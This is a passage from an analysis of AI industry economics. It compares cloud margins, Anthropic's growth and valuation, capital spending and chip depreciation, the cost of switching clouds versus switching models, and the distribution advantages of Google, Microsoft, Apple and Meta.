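Some of the 35-point difference in operating margin may come from how interest is recorded. In the quarter to September 2025, CoreWeave had revenue of $1.36 billion, an operating profit of $52 million, and interest costs of $311 million, or 23% of revenue. A cloud company that rents from a firm like CoreWeave covers that interest through its rent, which counts as an operating cost. When Amazon borrows to buy servers itself, the interest is recorded below operating profit and does not affect operating margin. The rest of Amazon's saving partly reflects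 its ability to borrow more cheaply than a young company.

Renting for a year also lets a provider leave if demand falls, which it couldn't do if it had signed a 15-year lease and bought the servers. Operating margin in a year of shortage doesn't reflect this flexibility.

Jassy was comparing neoclouds with leased buildings, not Trainium with Nvidia's GPUs. A provider could fill a leased building entirely with GPUs and still avoid the neocloud's markup. On the same call, Jassy said that running on its own chip gave Amazon "structural cost advantages", but he gave no figure.

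Even if he is right about the 35 points, the effect on a large cloud company can be modest. A provider that used neoclouds for a tenth of its revenue would lose 3.5 points of overall margin. Recent results at Google and Microsoft are consistent with this. Google's margin rose while it rented expensive outside capacity, and Microsoft has used neoclouds heavily since 2023.

### Anthropic's growth without its own chips

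Anthropic's revenue rose by $15.6 billion, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. Google Cloud's revenue grew by about the same amount, and AWS's grew by $13 billion. These figures overlap because Anthropic sells part of its output through the cloud companies and pays them for computing. Still, a company that owned almost none of the lower layers added about as much revenue in a year as an incumbent with its own chips, data centres and models.

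Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19, 2026. This was about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a very high valuation for a firm that was losing money. Under the simple form of the complementary-assets argument, a lab that depended on its rivals for computing should be worth far less, because imitators could quickly remove the profit from a good model.

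The valuation is a forecast and has been unstable. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45% above it by December 4. Growth had also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Buyers of the shares may be betting that Anthropic will acquire the layers it lacks, since it has started leasing its own computing and has considered designing a chip. It already has some assets that are hard to copy quickly, including business customers, coding tools and software that runs Claude on several kinds of chip. Still, it could not have reached this position without models good enough to bring in the money first.

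Anthropic's success also makes the cloud companies' profits look more dependent on model quality. At the end of 2025, Microsoft reported a $625 billion backlog of signed but unfulfilled contracts, of which about 45%, or $281 billion, came from OpenAI. Anthropic has promised Amazon, Google and Microsoft a combined total of at least $276 billion, about four years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its spending commitments to all companies, roughly $895 billion, equal 13 years of revenue at that rate.

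These contracts are long-term, and Anthropic can meet them if it keeps growing. But the cloud companies are relying on customers whose income depends on staying near the top of the rankings. If a cheaper rival took Anthropic's business, Google and Amazon might gain the rival as a customer, or might have to renegotiate with a lab that could no longer pay. A cloud company can survive the failure of any one model more easily than the lab that built it, but it would have much more trouble if customers stopped paying high prices for models in general.

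### Negative cash flow and ageing chips

During a building boom, the cloud companies' profits can rise while their cash runs out. A company that buys a $6 million server system pays the whole price at once, but if it expects to use the system for six years, it subtracts only $1 million a year from profit, a charge called depreciation. Free cash flow is the money left from operations after a company pays for buildings and equipment, so it drops by the full $6 million when the company pays.

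| | Alphabet, July–September 2026 | Amazon, October 2025–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $42.3 billion | $168.3 billion |
| Spending on property and equipment | $51.4 billion | $210.7 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$42.4 billion |

The two columns cover different lengths of time. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow over a full year was still positive at $19.7 billion, though down 73%. Some of the third-quarter shortfall came from tax payments, slower-paying customers and a build-up of inventory. Inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. The company did not explain the increase, but TPU systems awaiting sale probably account for much of it.

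Capital spending was the larger cause. Alphabet's capital spending more than doubled from a year earlier and took up 40% of its revenue. To pay for this and other needs, the company borrowed $28.7 billion in one quarter, sold $12.4 billion of new shares and bought back none. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and "meaningfully more" in 2027. Jassy says Amazon has a "clear line of sight" to good returns, and AWS's 39% growth gives that claim some support. The incumbents can finance this spending because their older businesses are so profitable, but operating profits understate the cost of a defence that needs new shares and debt.

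Capital spending will reduce profits later, through depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the quarter, about a sixth of what it spent on new equipment and buildings. If everything it bought in that quarter lasted six years, depreciation would rise by $2.1 billion a quarter, and four quarters of such spending would double it. Buildings last much longer than six years, so depreciation should rise more slowly than that, but revenue will have to keep growing to maintain margins.

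The companies also have to guess how long chips will be useful, and they have disagreed. In early 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years was more realistic, and that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

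If a cloud company buys $100 billion of accelerators, its annual depreciation expense is $16.7 billion over six years or $33.3 billion over three. The difference is nearly a quarter of AWS's annualized third-quarter operating profit. High rents for older GPUs and Trainium chips are so far evidence against Burry's argument, but those rents could fall when the shortage ends. Custom chips might then lose value faster than GPUs, though their owners paid less for them.

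### Why the accounts cannot isolate integration

The high margins of AWS and Google Cloud come partly from products that predate the AI boom. AWS earns much of its money from storage, databases and ordinary servers, and Google Cloud's revenue includes the office software in Google Workspace. Neither company reports its profit on AI computing separately. Jassy said AI margins were "rapidly improving" and ahead of where the ordinary cloud business had been at the same age, which implies they were still below AWS's average.

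A company's accounts also combine the effects of several kinds of ownership. AWS has its own chips, cheap borrowing, long leases and hundreds of thousands of existing customers. CoreWeave has data centres but none of these advantages, and it earned a far lower margin. The two results don't show which of the advantages caused the gap.

Microsoft is probably the most useful comparison, because its custom chips were years behind Google's and Amazon's. Its Intelligent Cloud division still had a margin of 42% at the end of 2025. The division includes server software that is very profitable and costs almost nothing to copy, so the figure doesn't show that Microsoft's AI business was better than its competitors'. But a margin that high suggests that in-house accelerators were not the main source of a cloud company's profit.

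The shortage also raises profits for everyone with working machines, whatever chips they contain. Isolating the chip's contribution would require a like-for-like cost comparison with GPUs, which neither Google nor Amazon has published. Measuring the value of combining chips with models would also require knowing what Google DeepMind would pay for TPUs as an independent customer.

### Changing a model and changing a cloud

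Part of the incumbents' strength could come from customers who find it hard to leave. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority investigated cloud services for almost two years and reported in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, with Google a distant third. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year.

The CMA found technical and commercial obstacles to switching cloud providers. Each cloud has its own databases, security settings and management tools, so customers have to rebuild parts of their systems to move. Providers also charge for transferring data out. The CMA concluded that Microsoft also made some of its software more expensive to run on Amazon's and Google's clouds than on its own. Amazon and Microsoft rejected the main findings and described the market as highly competitive. A low rate of switching can also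 mean that customers are satisfied, and the companies compete hard for new work even when old work stays where it is.

The CMA's inquiry group recommended investigating Amazon and Microsoft under Britain's newer digital competition law, which would let the CMA impose rules on each company. In March 2026 the CMA instead announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software, after Microsoft and Amazon offered changes to transfer fees and to how well their clouds work with others. The European Commission opened inquiries into both clouds in November 2025. From January 2027, European law will ban charges for switching cloud providers.

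Ending transfer fees might not change much. At Amazon's standard prices, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) out costs roughly $54,000, and since 2024 Amazon has waived the fee for customers who leave entirely. The engineering work costs far more. A hypothetical company spends $2 million a year on cloud services and $1 million on an AI model, and is offered a 10% lower price for each.

| | Change of model | Change of cloud |
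|---|---|---|
| Work needed | 2 engineers for a month | 20 engineers for a year |
| One-time cost | about $33,000 | $4 million |
| Saving per year | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Time to recover the cost | 4 months | 20 years |

Changing a model can be as simple as entering a new name in a program, but the company still has to test its prompts, check the quality of the answers and adjust anything that depended on the old model's behavior. On Bedrock, a customer can often switch models without moving any data or signing a new contract. Because switching models is easier than switching clouds, model companies face fiercer competition than cloud companies, which have more room to keep their prices up.

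The difference may be getting smaller. A business that gives agents access to its files, trains staff to use one lab's tools and stores months of instructions and memory with that lab will find it harder to leave. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that customers of integrated companies in general may likewise face substantial costs when they move if they have adapted their data, security and staff skills to one ecosystem. The article is a review with no measurements of its own. Coding agents, however, can make it easier to switch clouds, because they can rewrite programs for another cloud more cheaply than people could.

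Cloud companies also get new AI work because they already hold customers' data. Jassy described customers who store their data with Amazon, run models close to it, and then buy more storage and computing for training and agents. A cloud company that designed no accelerators and used only Nvidia's GPUs would benefit in the same way. But Jassy also estimated that about 85% of the world's spending on information technology still goes to systems on companies' own premises. Much of the market has therefore not chosen a cloud yet, and firms making that choice may care a lot about which models and chips each one offers.

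### Search, Office and access to users

Distribution is the ability to put a product in front of people. Google can add AI answers to Search and place Gemini on Android phones without persuading anyone to install something new. In the third quarter, revenue from Search and related advertising rose 12% to $63.4 billion, and Sundar Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. The Gemini app had reached a billion users. Google achieved most of that growth without a new model at the top of the rankings.

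These results fit the view that an incumbent only needs a model good enough to keep its existing users. They also weaken the early fear that chatbots would quickly destroy search advertising. TPUs probably make it cheaper for Google to answer so many questions, but it would have the same access to users if it ran Gemini on GPUs. In September 2025, an American judge limited how Google can use that access by barring it from signing exclusive agreements to distribute Search or Gemini, though it may still pay to be the default.

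Distribution can fail badly, as it did with Microsoft's Copilot. In January 2026, Microsoft had more than 450 million paid business users of its Office subscriptions but had sold them only about 15 million Copilot seats, a little over 3%. At the list price of $30 a month, those seats would bring in about $5.4 billion a year, a small amount for Microsoft. Many customers evidently did not think the assistant was worth the extra money, even though it was built into programs they used every day. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users without a search engine, a phone or an office suite to promote it.

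Distribution works better when the AI feature is free or replaces something the customer already uses than when the customer has to decide separately to buy it. Even when customers face that decision, Microsoft has one advantage, which is that it can change the model inside Copilot. It began with OpenAI's models and later added Anthropic's, so users can get a better model without leaving Office.

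### Apple and Meta

**Apple** has a huge number of customers and designs excellent chips for its devices, but it has spent comparatively little on AI data centres. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini would underlie the next generation of Apple's own models, including those behind Siri. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. Apple's capital spending in its 2025 fiscal year was $12.7 billion. Alphabet spent four times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

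Apple announced a more capable Siri in June 2024 and then postponed it, which embarrassed the company, but iPhone sales still reached a record in the last quarter of 2025. Apple could also negotiate with several labs because more than one had a good enough model. In 2022 Google paid Apple about $20 billion to remain the default search engine in Safari, 20 times the reported price of the model. The two payments buy different things, but they suggest that access to Apple's users was worth much more than a licence for one of the world's best models.

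Apple's chips did little to solve its problem with large models because Apple designed them mainly for phones and computers. Its success is better evidence for the value of having customers than of owning every layer. Its position would weaken if Google stopped licensing its best models to Apple, or if people began choosing phones for their assistants.

**Meta** designs accelerators, builds data centres and trains its own models, but it has had no cloud business. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive, and recruited researchers from other labs with very large pay packages. By September 2026 it ranked third among labs on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta had owned chips and data centres throughout, so its recovery probably owed more to the new researchers and the large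 amount of computing it bought.

Meta earned $83.3 billion in operating profit in 2025 on revenue of $201 billion, nearly all of it from advertising. As with Google, that profit depends on billions of users the company had before the current models were released.

The same spending is riskier for Meta because it lacks cloud customers. If it builds too much, it must find a use for the machines in its own products, whereas Google and Amazon can rent theirs to a lab with a better model. On October 29, 2025, Meta and Alphabet both raised their plans for capital spending. The next day Meta's shares fell by 11% and Alphabet's rose by more than 2%. Meta had also reported a large one-time tax charge, but many investors pointed out that Alphabet had orders from companies waiting to rent its machines. Meta still planned in January 2026 to spend $115–135 billion that year, and by October it had also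 signed a new agreement with AWS.
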